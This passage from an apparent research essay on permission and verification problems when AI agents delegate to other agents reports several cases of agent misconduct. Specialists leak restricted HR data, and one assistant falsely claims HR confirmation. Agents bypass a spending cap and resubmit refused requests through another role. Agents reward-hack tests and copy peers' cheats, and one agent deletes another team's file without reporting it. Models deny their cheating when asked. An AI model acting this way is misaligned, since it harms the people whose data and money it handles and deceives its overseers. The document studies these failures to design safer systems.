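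In the 30 human-resources runs, the specialists never revealed anyone's pay, but performance ratings reached the employee 21 times. One plausible explanation is that the models withheld what is conventionally secret without checking what this employee was allowed to see. The assistants added little protection, forwarding restricted information in 70 of the 73 runs in which a specialist disclosed it.

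The researchers had planted unique strings in the protected fields, but an automatic search for exact matches found only 32 of the 70 leaks because the agents had paraphrased the rest. A search for telltale phrases the researchers had listed for each field found 64. A company that scans outgoing messages only for exact confidential strings could miss more than half of such leaks.

Every model leaked at least once. Four leaked in all nine of their runs, GPT-5.5 in three and Llama 3.3 70B in one. Llama's low figure may not reflect caution. In one human-resources run where it leaked nothing, the specialist returned a broken fragment of text, and the assistant falsely told the employee that HR had confirmed a colleague's transfer.

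The specialist could also find out what the employee was allowed to see by sending a question back to the delegating agent, whose reply would include the employee's verified identity and permissions. Specialists did this in only six runs, after they had already read the full record. They asked business questions, such as which fiscal year applied, and never asked about permissions. The replies included the permissions anyway, but no specialist used them to limit its answer.

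Ma and colleagues deliberately made the workflow vulnerable. They instructed the specialist to trust internal colleagues and give complete answers, gave it a tool that did not filter any fields, and made the restricted facts relevant to the question. The 77.8 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often real offices leak. Because these settings were the same in every run, the result also does not show which of them mattered most. The specialists' failure to ask about permissions is not very surprising, because the tool for asking was described only as sending a question to the delegating agent, which gave little indication that it would return a list of permissions. It is more worrying that specialists ignored the list once they had it.

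### Sending the requester's permissions along

To repair the workflow, the researchers replaced the free-form question with a structured handoff that must contain the original requester, the subject of the request, the fields that the requester may see, and the question. Ordinary software fills in the first two from the current session and takes the list of fields from the company's policy, so an agent cannot add permissions by writing them into its question. The specialist can still read the full record, but it is instructed to reveal only the listed fields.

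In 20 new runs, no restricted information reached the employee, and all 20 answers passed the task-completion test. In one run, the assistant called the finance specialist three times without the required structure, and the software rejected every call. The assistant then used the public directory to tell Alex that the allocation was pending, named the project's owner and recommended confirming the money before committing any.

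The result is promising, but the test was small. There were no leaks in 20 runs, but the 95 per cent confidence interval extends to a leak rate of 16.1 per cent. An answer needed only one relevant keyword to pass the completion test, so passing does not show that the answer was good. All 20 runs used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not one of the ten models in the original delegation experiment, so some of the improvement may come from the model rather than the repair. The last step still depends on the specialist following instructions. EAIR includes a stricter optional setting that filters the record before it reaches the specialist's model.

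### Services that do what the caller may not

The repair is an example of the *intersection rule*, under which an agent acts for a requester only where both have permission:

**permitted action = requester's permissions ∩ delegate's permissions**

Ibrahim and Li similarly validate every action against both the agent's own identity and the authority delegated to it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) builds the idea into its definition of a confused deputy, an agent that uses its own permission to access a resource for a user who lacks that permission. In its example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent should act with the employee's permissions and therefore refuse.

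That is the right outcome for a list of salaries, but the same definition would also rule out a lot of useful work. In the contract review, the legal agent may consult a subscription database of German court decisions that the planning agent has no right to open. Under the intersection rule, the legal agent could not use the database, although access to such sources is part of what the company is paying for.

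In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) call programs that properly do this *protected subsystems*. Only the subsystem's own programs can access its data directly, and everyone else has to use a fixed set of operations. Their examples include a file that gives out only the average of its contents and a collection of data that provides certain statistics but no individual entries. Similarly, if a supplier's fee rises with the company's average wage, a payroll agent could report that the average rose by 3 per cent this year without showing anyone a salary.

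Asking for that figure doesn't give the planning agent authority over payroll. With read access, the planning agent would decide which salaries to look at. When it requests the average, the payroll agent decides what to read and returns one number. The planning agent needs permission to make the request, but not to read the data behind the answer. The company could restate this as an intersection of permissions by treating "average wage rise" as a separate resource that both agents may read. But somebody would still have to set the service's policy by deciding that the figure is safe to release.

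Payments are a similar case. In an O'Reilly article whose author is developing a protocol for delegation, a payer asks a bookkeeping agent to make a payment, and the bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent to transfer the money. Only the banking agent needs authority over the bank account. According to the article, the banking agent needs confirmation only that the request came from an authorized bookkeeper. That seems too little, because in the invoice example a genuine agent passed on a stranger's instruction. The banking agent should also have proof that the payer approved paying this amount to this recipient.

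### Harmless requests that add up

A service can follow its policy on every request and still give away what the policy protects. Suppose the payroll agent reports that ten warehouse workers earn $50,000 on average, and that the nine workers other than Maria earn $48,000 on average. Maria's salary follows from the two answers:

**10 × $50,000 − 9 × $48,000 = $68,000**

Saltzer and Schroeder raised the possibility of learning individual entries from statistics in this way. A rule that every average must cover at least five people would not prevent it, since both groups are larger than that. The payroll agent has to consider its earlier answers, including those to other agents, because two agents could each ask for one of the averages and then combine the answers.

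EAIR's spending experiment suggests that agents do not reliably keep such totals within limits themselves. Five service agents, with roles such as billing and customer retention, deal with one customer's successive complaints. Each may pay the customer up to $20 without approval. A company handbook caps the total at $40 per customer per quarter, but no software enforces the cap. In 47 of 60 runs, payments that were each within the $20 limit together exceeded the $40 cap. In one run, the total had already reached $40 when the billing agent read it and paid another $10. The service-recovery agent then read the new total of $50 and paid $15 more.

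An agent exceeded the cap in 48 runs, and in 33 of them it could already see the earlier total. Only six of the 48 agents had searched the policy, and only one explicitly acknowledged the cap.

Ma and colleagues repaired this workflow by having software add up every role's payments before releasing any money. The cap held in all 20 new runs, which again used GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had broken the cap in two of its six original runs, so its improvement is smaller than the overall figures suggest. The repair also exposed a new way around the rules. After the software blocked one role's request and the finance agent rejected it, another role submitted the request again under its own $20 limit. The total stayed below $40, but the finance agent's refusal had no effect. A service therefore needs to record refusals as well as approvals, because otherwise an agent can keep making a refused request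 until another agent approves it.

### Choosing between the two rules

The alternative to the intersection rule is for the service to act on its own authority under its own policy, which specifies who may request each operation and with what inputs. The payroll agent's answers would differ as follows:

| Request | Intersection rule | Service's own policy |
|---|---|---|
| The planning agent asks for Maria's salary | Refuse | Refuse, unless the policy offers this |
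| The planning agent asks for the average wage rise | Refuse, because it may not read payroll | Answer, if the policy offers this |
| An HR manager who may read Maria's record asks for her salary | Answer | Answer only if the policy offers this |
| The planning agent asks for "anything relevant to the contract" | Use only records it may read | Refuse, because this is not a defined operation |

The intersection rule fits open-ended requests, such as those to a general office assistant or a search agent, where the requester chooses the record or the action and nobody can list the questions in advance. Its main drawback is that it blocks legitimate services. It also requires the requester's verified identity and up-to-date permissions at the point of action. That is manageable inside one company but harder between companies, because the legal firm has no reason to list in its systems what a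 buyer at the company may read.

In a longer chain, the rule must also specify whose permissions count. Suppose a purchasing director who may see payroll asks for a full contract review, and the legal agent asks the payroll agent for the wage figures on the director's behalf. The director and the payroll agent both have the permissions needed for the request, but the reply would give the company's wages to an outside law firm. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) calls for a separate decision at each trust boundary, since permission to read a document need not include permission to send it to someone else. The payroll agent should therefore check whether everyone who will receive the answer may see it. Requiring every agent in the chain to have permission is safer, but the agents in a long chain may have no permissions in common.

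Acting on the service's own authority suits operations that its owner can define in advance, such as reporting an average or paying an approved invoice. Someone has to design each operation, decide who may request it and consider what the answers could reveal when combined. These limits also have to be enforced. EAIR's original specialists acted on their own authority too, but the only safeguard between the full record and the employee was a model instructed to be helpful. A payroll agent that reads every salary but is prompted to reveal only averages has much the same weakness. It would be safer for ordinary code to calculate the average and give the model only the result.

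*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) treats the original requester's authorization as necessary but not sufficient for access further down the chain, and finds that no widely deployed system fully solves the problem for agents. Requiring the requester to have permission to make the request is sensible, but requiring permission to open the underlying data would be too strict, because it would rule out the payroll average and the legal database.

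A single request can need both rules. Hardy's compiler, for example, should have used the customer's authority for the file the customer chose and its own authority for the statistics. For the fee clause, the payroll department could offer an operation that takes a contract number and reports whether the fee matches the wage formula. The planning agent chooses the contract, so the payroll agent should check that the planning agent may read it. The payroll agent can then read the wages on its own authority and return only "yes" or "no". If the department has not approved such an operation, the planning agent should ask a person at the company who can approve it, and not look for another agent with access to payroll.

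## May an agent delegate a task it lacks the skill to do?

The planning agent has permission to handle the liability clause but lacks the skill. It is sensible for it to ask a legal agent that knows more, as long as someone can check the answer. Checking is easy for some tasks but hard for a legal opinion, because the checker needs much the same skill as the legal agent.

### Hiring a skill

Machines have delegated tasks they lacked the ability to do since at least 1980. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a network in which one machine, the manager, announces a task, others bid for it, and the manager awards a contract to the most suitable bidder. A contractor may split its task and announce the parts, becoming a manager itself. Smith's main example is a network of sensors that tracks vehicles. A manager without a sensor in an area can get readings from there by announcing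 that bidders must have one.

Work that built on this protocol largely assumed that bidders were honest and had stable skills, as Mittal (2026) points out in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*. That was reasonable for sensors, which a machine either has or lacks, but a bidder's claim to be skilled in German law is much harder to assess.

Attenuation, the rule against widening authority at a handover, does not apply to ability. The legal agent gets its access to the contract from the planning agent, but it already had its knowledge of German law. If designers applied the rule to ability, a chain would have little point because no agent in it could be better at anything than the first one.

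A delegator doesn't need to master the delegate's work to delegate well. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of feudal reinforcement learning, in which a "manager" network sets goals for a "worker" network and learns which goals lead to reward without learning the worker's individual moves. However, the manager's environment supplies that reward automatically, while most delegators have no such signal and need another way to check the work.

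The planning agent still has to specify the task, choose a delegate and check the result, and a lack of skill can hurt it at each step. For example, German law controls a company's standard terms much more strictly than terms negotiated individually, and an agent that doesn't know this may not mention whether the liability clause is standard or negotiated. The legal agent can ask, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that models trained to follow instructions may be reluctant to challenge a request. They want agents to stop and question a request that is harmless but ambiguous. To choose a delegate, the planning agent has to weigh candidates' claims about themselves and their results on test tasks. Tasks differ most at the checking step.

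### Checking a product without computing it

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that shows how cheap checking can be. It concerns the multiplication of matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, or a billion when n is 1,000. Suppose a delegator sends off matrices A and B, and the delegate returns a matrix C that is supposed to be their product. The delegator then takes these steps:

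1. It picks a random column r of n zeros and ones.
2. It multiplies B by r, and then multiplies A by the result.
3. It multiplies C by r.
4. It rejects C if the two answers differ.

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes only n² multiplications. The test does this three times, so each check needs about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion.

A correct C always passes, because A(Br) equals (AB)r. A wrong C passes at most half the time. To see why, let D be the difference AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d somewhere, say in column j. The row that contains d contributes this to the result:

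**d × rⱼ + (terms from the other columns)**

With all the other entries of r fixed, the total can be zero for at most one of the two possible values of rⱼ. Since rⱼ is a coin flip, this row exposes the error with probability at least one half.

For a small example, let the rows of A be (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the rows of B be (5, 6) and (7, 8). The rows of the true product are (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the delegate returns 51 in place of 50:

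| Random column r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Caught |

Each repeat of the check with a fresh random column halves the chance of a miss. After 20 checks that chance is at most 1 in 1,048,576, and the delegator has done only about 60 million multiplications, 6 per cent of the number needed to compute the product. The delegator doesn't need to trust the delegate or know its method, but it must keep r secret until it has received C, because a delegate that knew r in advance could build a wrong matrix that passes.

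### Weak verifiers and strong provers

Freivalds' test works for one kind of problem, and interactive proofs extend the idea to many others. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define an interactive proof as an exchange of messages between a prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier with limited power. The exchange must have *completeness*, which means that some prover can convince the verifier of any true statement with high probability. It must also have *soundness*, which means that no prover, even a dishonest one, can convince the verifier of a false statement except with low probability.

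Their example concerns graphs, which are networks of dots joined by lines. Two graphs are the same if relabelling the dots can turn one into the other. Suppose a delegate claims that two large graphs are different. The delegator secretly picks one, shuffles its labels and asks the delegate which graph it picked. If the graphs differ, a strong enough delegate can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the delegate can only guess, and its chance of guessing correctly 23 times in a row is about 1 in 8.4 million. After 23 correct answers, the delegator can be almost certain that the graphs differ, even though it couldn't work this out itself.

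Real agents don't have unlimited computing power. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008) dealt with this in *Delegating Computation*, subtitled "Interactive Proofs for Muggles" because its provers need no magic. Their theorem concerns computations that one can lay out in a regular way as a circuit, with layers of simple operations that each feed the next. For an input of length n and a circuit with d layers, an honest prover needs only polynomial time, and:

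**verifier's time = n × (a polynomial in d and log n)**

If the circuit has few layers, the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input, even when the full computation takes far longer. The prover begins by claiming an output. The verifier then asks random questions that reduce a claim about each layer to a claim about the layer below, until only a claim about the input remains, which the verifier can check alone. The guarantee holds however much computing power a dishonest prover has. The verifier saves less time when the computation is a long series of steps that each depend on the last. Someone also has to write the task as an exact computation, and nobody has done that for the question of whether a German court would uphold a particular clause.

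A delegate also has to be able to produce the proof. Shu and colleagues tested this with MERLIN-BENCH, a set of 100 cases from 15 families of problems. Each agent had to convince a verifier, which was ordinary software, by following a set protocol. The researchers tested ten models and ran two of them, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, three times each. The average numbers of cases passed were:

| Type of proof | Cases | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
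|---|---|---|---|
| A single piece of evidence, such as a solution to a puzzle | 36 | 25.0 | 19.7 |
| An exchange over several rounds | 40 | 21.0 | 9.3 |
| A proof in an existing formal tool, such as Lean | 24 | 16.0 | 12.3 |
| All | 100 | 62.0 | 41.3 |

Many failures had little to do with the underlying problem. Sol failed eight multi-round cases despite finding the right method, and Terra failed seven this way. Practical advice, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time for the final submission, raised Terra's passes from 9 to 14 out of 40. Taking away the agents' tools had a much larger effect, reducing Sol's passes on 18 of the single-evidence cases from 12 to 2.

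So a delegator that insists on a proof will turn away some delegates that know how to solve the problem. That is usually worth it, because accepting a bad answer may do much more harm than having to try again after rejecting a good one. The pass rates depend on how the researchers chose the cases. They kept only those that Sol could prove within ten minutes when it had the hidden solution, and that at least one weaker model failed. OpenAI has since released newer models, which would probably do better. MERLIN-BENCH also doesn't test whether an agent could design a sound check for someone else's work, which a delegator has to do.

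### Splitting the opinion into checkable parts

The legal agent might return an opinion that quotes a statute, cites a judgment and still misapplies the law. The planning agent would miss the mistake because it lacks the legal skill to write the opinion itself. Tomašev and colleagues treat how easily a result can be checked as a property of the task, which they call verifiability. Formal proofs and code with tests are highly verifiable, so a delegator can accept them from an agent it does not know. Open-ended research is hard to verify and calls for either a highly trusted delegate or expensive human oversight. They propose several remedies for such tasks but have not tested them in experiments.

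One is *contract-first decomposition*. The delegator hands over a task only if it can verify the outcome precisely. If it can't, it keeps splitting the task until the parts match the checks available. For the liability clause, that might give:

| Part of the opinion | Can the planning agent check it? |
|---|---|
| The contract contains the clause as quoted | Yes |
| The German Civil Code contains the section as quoted | Yes |
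| The cited judgment exists and contains the quoted passage | Only with access to the case database |
| The section applies to this contract | No |
| A court would strike the clause down | No |

The first three checks are useful because they would catch invented quotations. But suppose the clause is in the supplier's standard terms, and the opinion relies on section 309 of the Civil Code, which bars certain exclusions of liability in such terms. The opinion could quote section 309 accurately and still apply the wrong section, because section 310 makes section 309 inapplicable to standard terms used against a business. The court would have to apply the general fairness test in section 307, which might lead to a different result. An opinion that overlooked this would pass every check the planning agent could make. The checks also can't reveal an invalid clause that the legal agent failed to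 mention.

Splitting the task therefore shrinks the part that nobody can check but doesn't remove it. Under a strict reading of Tomašev and colleagues, the planning agent may not delegate the remaining part to another agent and should mark it for a person instead. This rule is too strict for low-stakes work, where a probably correct opinion is better than none, but it is sensible for a contract that the company is about to sign.

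Automatic tests can also encourage agents to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work, 33 per cent cheated to pass. A delegator that splits a job into small tested pieces should probably keep some of the tests hidden.

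### Asking someone who knows

Tomašev and colleagues propose outside checks at two points. Before a handover, an agent that is allowed to delegate but doesn't know enough to judge other agents may need an external verifier to review the plan and approve the transfer of permissions. After the work comes back, a delegator that lacks the expertise to check it can send it to a specialised auditing agent, a certified human expert or a panel.

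An auditor can help even if the planning agent knows as little about auditors of German legal opinions as it does about German lawyers. If the lawyer and the auditor make different mistakes, a bad opinion gets through only when the lawyer errs and the auditor fails to notice. An auditor helps more if someone at the company who knows German law has approved the auditor in advance, because the planning agent then doesn't have to choose one itself.

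Financial penalties are a weaker substitute. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a delegate deposit money before it starts. The task would count as successful unless the delegator challenged the result within a set period, and a panel would settle any dispute. This works only if the delegator can recognise bad work. Otherwise it has no reason to file a challenge, and the legal agent would get its deposit back. If someone finds the mistake after the deadline, the delegate's reputation suffers, but the company may already have signed.

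### Signed reports from further down

The legal opinion also depends on the translation. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the legal agent check the translation, then write and sign a short report on it (their example gives a quality score of 0.87). The planning agent would then check the legal agent's own work and confirm that the legal agent had checked the translator's work. This would be useful only if a trusted third party certified the legal agent's checking process.

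The signature proves who reported the score of 0.87, but not that the score is right. The legal agent is liable to the company for the translator's mistakes, so it also has a reason not to check closely for them. If, like the planning agent, it can't read the original language, it might sign a report on a translation that nobody in the chain could judge.

A report would be more useful if it described the check, because the planning agent can't assess a bare score. Even an agent that speaks only one language could assess a statement such as "A second translator, who had not seen the first version, agreed on all six pages."

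### How reliability falls along a chain

Suppose three agents work in sequence, each is right 85 per cent of the time, and the final result is right only if all three are. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of a correct result is:

**0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.61**

Mittal gives the example of a chain of agents that extract obligations from a contract, summarise its clauses and resolve its cross-references. None of the agents reports a problem, yet the final result is wrong about 40 per cent of the time. With ten such agents, it would be wrong about 80 per cent of the time.

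Now add a check after each agent. Let r be the agent's reliability and v the share of its mistakes that the check catches. Assume that the check never rejects correct work. A mistake slips through with probability (1 − r)(1 − v). If someone corrects every mistake that the check catches, the reliability of each step becomes:

**1 − (1 − r)(1 − v)**

A check that catches half of all mistakes raises 0.85 to 0.925. Over three steps that gives about 0.79, and a check that catches 80 per cent gives 0.91. But catching a mistake and correcting it are separate jobs, and a delegator without the skill may manage only the first. For a check that catches half of all mistakes, the outcomes are:

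| | Correct result | Wrong result | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 61% | 39% | 0% |
| The chain stops when a check catches a mistake | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| Someone corrects each mistake that a check catches | 79% | 21% | 0% |

Stopping the chain more than halves the number of wrong results, though it doesn't produce any more correct ones. If the company can wait until next week to sign a contract, avoiding wrong results may matter most.

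Mittal also simulated chains of five agents. Without safeguards, the result was correct about 5 per cent of the time, compared with more than 80 per cent in a system with safeguards and a check at each step. Most of that difference came from using better agents, which were each right 92 per cent of the time rather than 55 per cent. A chain of five of the better agents would be right 66 per cent of the time without checks. The checks, which caught half of all mistakes, added about 16 points. Mittal assumed the accuracy and detection rates, so the simulation illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't measure how real agents perform.

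The arithmetic also assumes that agents make mistakes independently, but agents that share training data tend to fail on the same inputs. This helps in a chain without checks. If all three agents fail on exactly the same 15 per cent of contracts, the chain is right 85 per cent of the time instead of 61. But shared mistakes make checks less effective. A checker that catches half of all mistakes on average may catch none of those it would have made itself. Shared mistakes also reduce the benefit of voting. A majority of three independent agents, each right 85 per cent of the time, is right 94 per cent of the time. If the three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 85 per cent of the time, at three times the price of one agent. Mittal names correlated errors as a limit on the formula but doesn't measure them.

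Vaid found that agents can also acquire each other's faults. Across 17 preregistered experiments with six models and 20,111 agents, 94 per cent of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. These agents could see their teammates' work, which agents at separate firms often can't. But a chain that sends its full working papers to every member creates the same exposure. An auditor should therefore decide what a correct opinion must contain before it reads the legal agent's reasoning.

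### Taking returned work at face value

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a checker on this principle and described it in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*. Language models play six separate roles, and ordinary software computes the verdict:

1. One model breaks the finished work into claims.
2. Another writes the acceptance criteria from the task alone, without seeing the worker's account. This prevents the worker from narrowing the goal to, for example, "the provided tests pass".
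3. A critic looks for criteria that are missing or too strict.
4. Other models propose a check for each criterion, run it on the delivered files and review the evidence.
5. The software combines the results into a verdict that ranges from "verified" to "refuted". A check that crashes or cannot run never counts as a pass.

The researchers tried this on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with five finished runs for each task. On 36 tasks, some runs had succeeded and others had failed. The checker ranked a successful run first, or tied for first, on 30 of them. A simpler checker that used the same model but only read and scored the transcripts did so on 24. Of the simpler checker's 180 scores, 139 fell between 0.45 and 0.55, so they hardly distinguished the runs.

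The checker also helped by sending counterexamples to an agent that was still working. With the checker, the agent solved 11 of 12 problems from the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath instead of 8, 73 of 87 terminal tasks instead of 63, and 45 of 50 tasks from the security benchmark CyberGym instead of 37. The worker and the checker used the same model, which suggests that a checker doesn't have to be more skilled than the worker if it can run tests. Some of the gain may come from extra effort, though, because runs with the checker took about ten times as long. The researchers ran each task only once in each condition, and the agent solved six of the terminal tasks only without the checker.

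In one case the checker found an error in work that the benchmark had given full marks. The task was to write a fast function for finding a matrix's dominant eigenvalue and eigenvector. The worker added a shortcut for 2 × 2 matrices that gave wrong answers on some inputs, and kept it even though its own stress test had reported a failure. The benchmark's correctness tests used only one matrix of each size, while the checker tried 4,083 inputs and found one that failed. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, or cheating to satisfy an automatic test. But the failing matrix mixed numbers around 10²³ with numbers below 1, so the error may have been carelessness instead. Either way, the function did not meet the stated requirement.

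The checker also made mistakes. On two tasks, it marked a failed run as "verified" because its checks relied on files that the worker had left behind. On two others, it refuted the only successful run because it read the instructions too literally. All three benchmarks consist of problems whose answers a machine can check, so these results are little evidence of how well the same method would handle a legal opinion.

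How much checking a delegate needs depends heavily on its model. In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as having 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

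| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The last figure comes from Faisal and the others from Gray Swan. The range matters more than the exact numbers. Suppose an undetected cheat costs the company $1,000 and a check catches half of all cheats. The check would be worth $4 per task for a delegate with the lowest cheating rate and $314 for one with the highest. But the planning agent can't see which model the legal agent runs on, so it may not know which figure applies. A low cheating rate also doesn't guarantee a low error rate, because an honest agent can still be wrong about section 309.

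Asking the delegate whether it cheated is a poor substitute for checking. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, asked models that had attempted to cheat whether they had done so. The models did not consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have believed that the rules allowed it, in which case even an honest answer would not have revealed the cheating.

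For low-stakes tasks with reversible effects, accepting the work without checking it can be the right choice. Tomašev and colleagues accept that below some level of stakes, an elaborate check takes more effort than the task justifies. A summary for internal use may fall below that level, but a liability clause in a contract the company is about to sign does not.

### Duties that stay with the delegator

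Courts have long dealt with people who hire a skill they lack. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a driver's brakes failed and her car hit another. A mechanic had overhauled the brakes badly about three months earlier, and she had no reason to suspect a problem. The California Supreme Court still held her liable, because the duty to keep a car's brakes in safe working order was *nondelegable*. She could have someone else do the repair and could try to recover her losses from the mechanic, but the injured driver did not have to seek compensation from the mechanic instead of her.

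The UK Supreme Court applied a similar idea in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). A ten-year-old girl suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson provided by an outside contractor. The court held that the council's duty to take care of pupils during the school day extended to the lesson, so the council could hire swimming teachers but would be liable for their negligence. One reason was that the pupil had no control over whether the school taught her itself or used a contractor. Similarly, people affected by a decision often have no control over whether one agent passes it to another.

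European data protection law applies this directly to chains of delegation. Under Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a firm that processes personal data on a company's behalf needs the company's written authorisation before it brings in another processor. If the second processor breaches its data protection obligations, the first remains fully liable to the company. So if the six pages sent for translation name any employees, and the legal firm handles the pages on the company's behalf, the firm needs the company's permission to share them and cannot escape liability by blaming the translator.

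Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks" for long delegation chains. At agreed points, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask a person for renewed authority. An AI agent has no money to pay damages, so in practice the firm that runs it must accept the liability. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against putting a person in the chain just to take the blame, with no real control over the outcome. A manager at the company who has to approve the liability clause should therefore have the time and budget to ask a German lawyer about it.

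## Can an agent's own account of its ability be trusted?

Before it delegates the liability clause, the planning agent has to recognise that it can't do the job itself, and then decide whether the legal agent can. The easiest evidence to get on both points is what each agent reports about itself. Such a report can be wrong because the agent misjudges its own ability, or because the firm behind it earns more by exaggerating it.

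### Predicting success before starting

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model was shown 1,140 short Python tasks and asked how likely it was to solve each one, with a warning that a failure would be very costly. Each model also attempted the tasks separately.

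Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were somewhat better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend, so a stronger model is not necessarily a better judge of itself. The researchers had to switch off the models' hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before predicting whether it would succeed. The results may therefore understate what the reasoning models can do.

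In another experiment, a wrong estimate cost money. Each model received nine programming contracts in a row, which it could accept or decline. A correct solution earned $1, a wrong one lost $1, and declining cost nothing. The researchers drew the tasks in equal proportions from 271 that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. On average, a model that accepted every contract would break even, and one with perfect self-knowledge would earn $4.50.

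The models could see how their earlier contracts had turned out. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time. It got no better at telling which tasks it could do, but its profits rose because it had become more selective. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing. All the models kept predicting success more than half the time, although half of the tasks were beyond them.

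The models chose sensibly given their estimates. Each accepted a contract roughly when its predicted chance of success passed a consistent threshold, so bad estimates caused most of the bad decisions. In delegation, an overconfident planning agent may work on the liability clause itself instead of looking for a lawyer, and an overconfident legal agent may accept a case it should decline.

Experience within a single task didn't reliably help. Barkan and colleagues also ran ten model set-ups, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, on 499 longer software tasks and asked for a new estimate after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in that experiment, became much less overconfident. Models with reasoning switched on did no better than the others.

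### Judging the finished work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used harder tasks and newer models. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, where a solution changes about four files on average. Another copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before each attempt, when it could read the task and the existing code. It estimated again afterwards, when it could also read the finished patch but could not run tests. In one version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

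| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average prediction before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average prediction afterwards | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average prediction after a bug hunt | 61% | 62% | 47% |

The copies' mistakes were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, the copies gave 62 per cent of the failed attempts at least a 70 per cent chance of success, but gave only 11 per cent of the successful attempts less than a 30 per cent chance.

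An overconfident agent's predictions can still be useful if it is more confident about the tasks it goes on to solve. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' self-knowledge, distinguishes *calibration*, how well confidence matches the actual success rate, from *sensitivity*, how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. An agent that solves 35 of 100 tasks and predicts "35 per cent" every time is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions are useless for deciding which tasks to pass on. If it instead predicts 95 per cent for the tasks it solves and 90 per cent for those it fails, it is badly calibrated, but a delegator that noticed the pattern could route every task correctly. The survey reports conflicting findings on how good models' confidence judgements are.

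One measure of sensitivity is how often a randomly chosen solved task received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing scores 0.5. Estimates made before the work scored 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. Estimates made afterwards, when the agents could see the finished patch, scored 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. All three scores were lower with the extra information, though with only 100 tasks the drops could be chance.

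Kaddour and colleagues' figures suggest that seeing the finished work didn't reliably improve the agents' estimates. Calibration error rose from 0.35 to 0.42 for GPT, barely changed for Claude, and fell from 0.77 to 0.66 for Gemini. The paper also describes the later estimates as less well calibrated, but the figures support this only for GPT. The lack of reliable improvement is a problem for delegators, who would want such an estimate to check the result.

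They attribute this to a plausible patch reassuring the reviewer. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the attempt, the estimating copy put the chance of success at 45 per cent, because the agent would have to know the exact name of an internal setting without looking it up. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewing copy raised the figure to 82 per cent, but the patch failed.

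The bug hunt gave the best calibration for all three models, but for GPT it lowered the estimates by about the same amount on good patches as on bad ones. A standard statistical rescaling of GPT's ordinary estimates cut the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug hunt. So a delegator that records an agent's predictions and results can correct for general overconfidence without changing the agent. This can't improve sensitivity, because lowering every estimate by the same rule leaves their order unchanged.

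Asking several models did not make the predictions reliable either. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87 per cent of the tasks, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right.

### Recognising a missing tool

All of these models are about a year old or older, so the exact gaps are probably out of date. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) covers 18 models, including the more recent GPT-5.5, but it studies a different kind of self-knowledge, namely whether a model can tell when it needs an outside tool.

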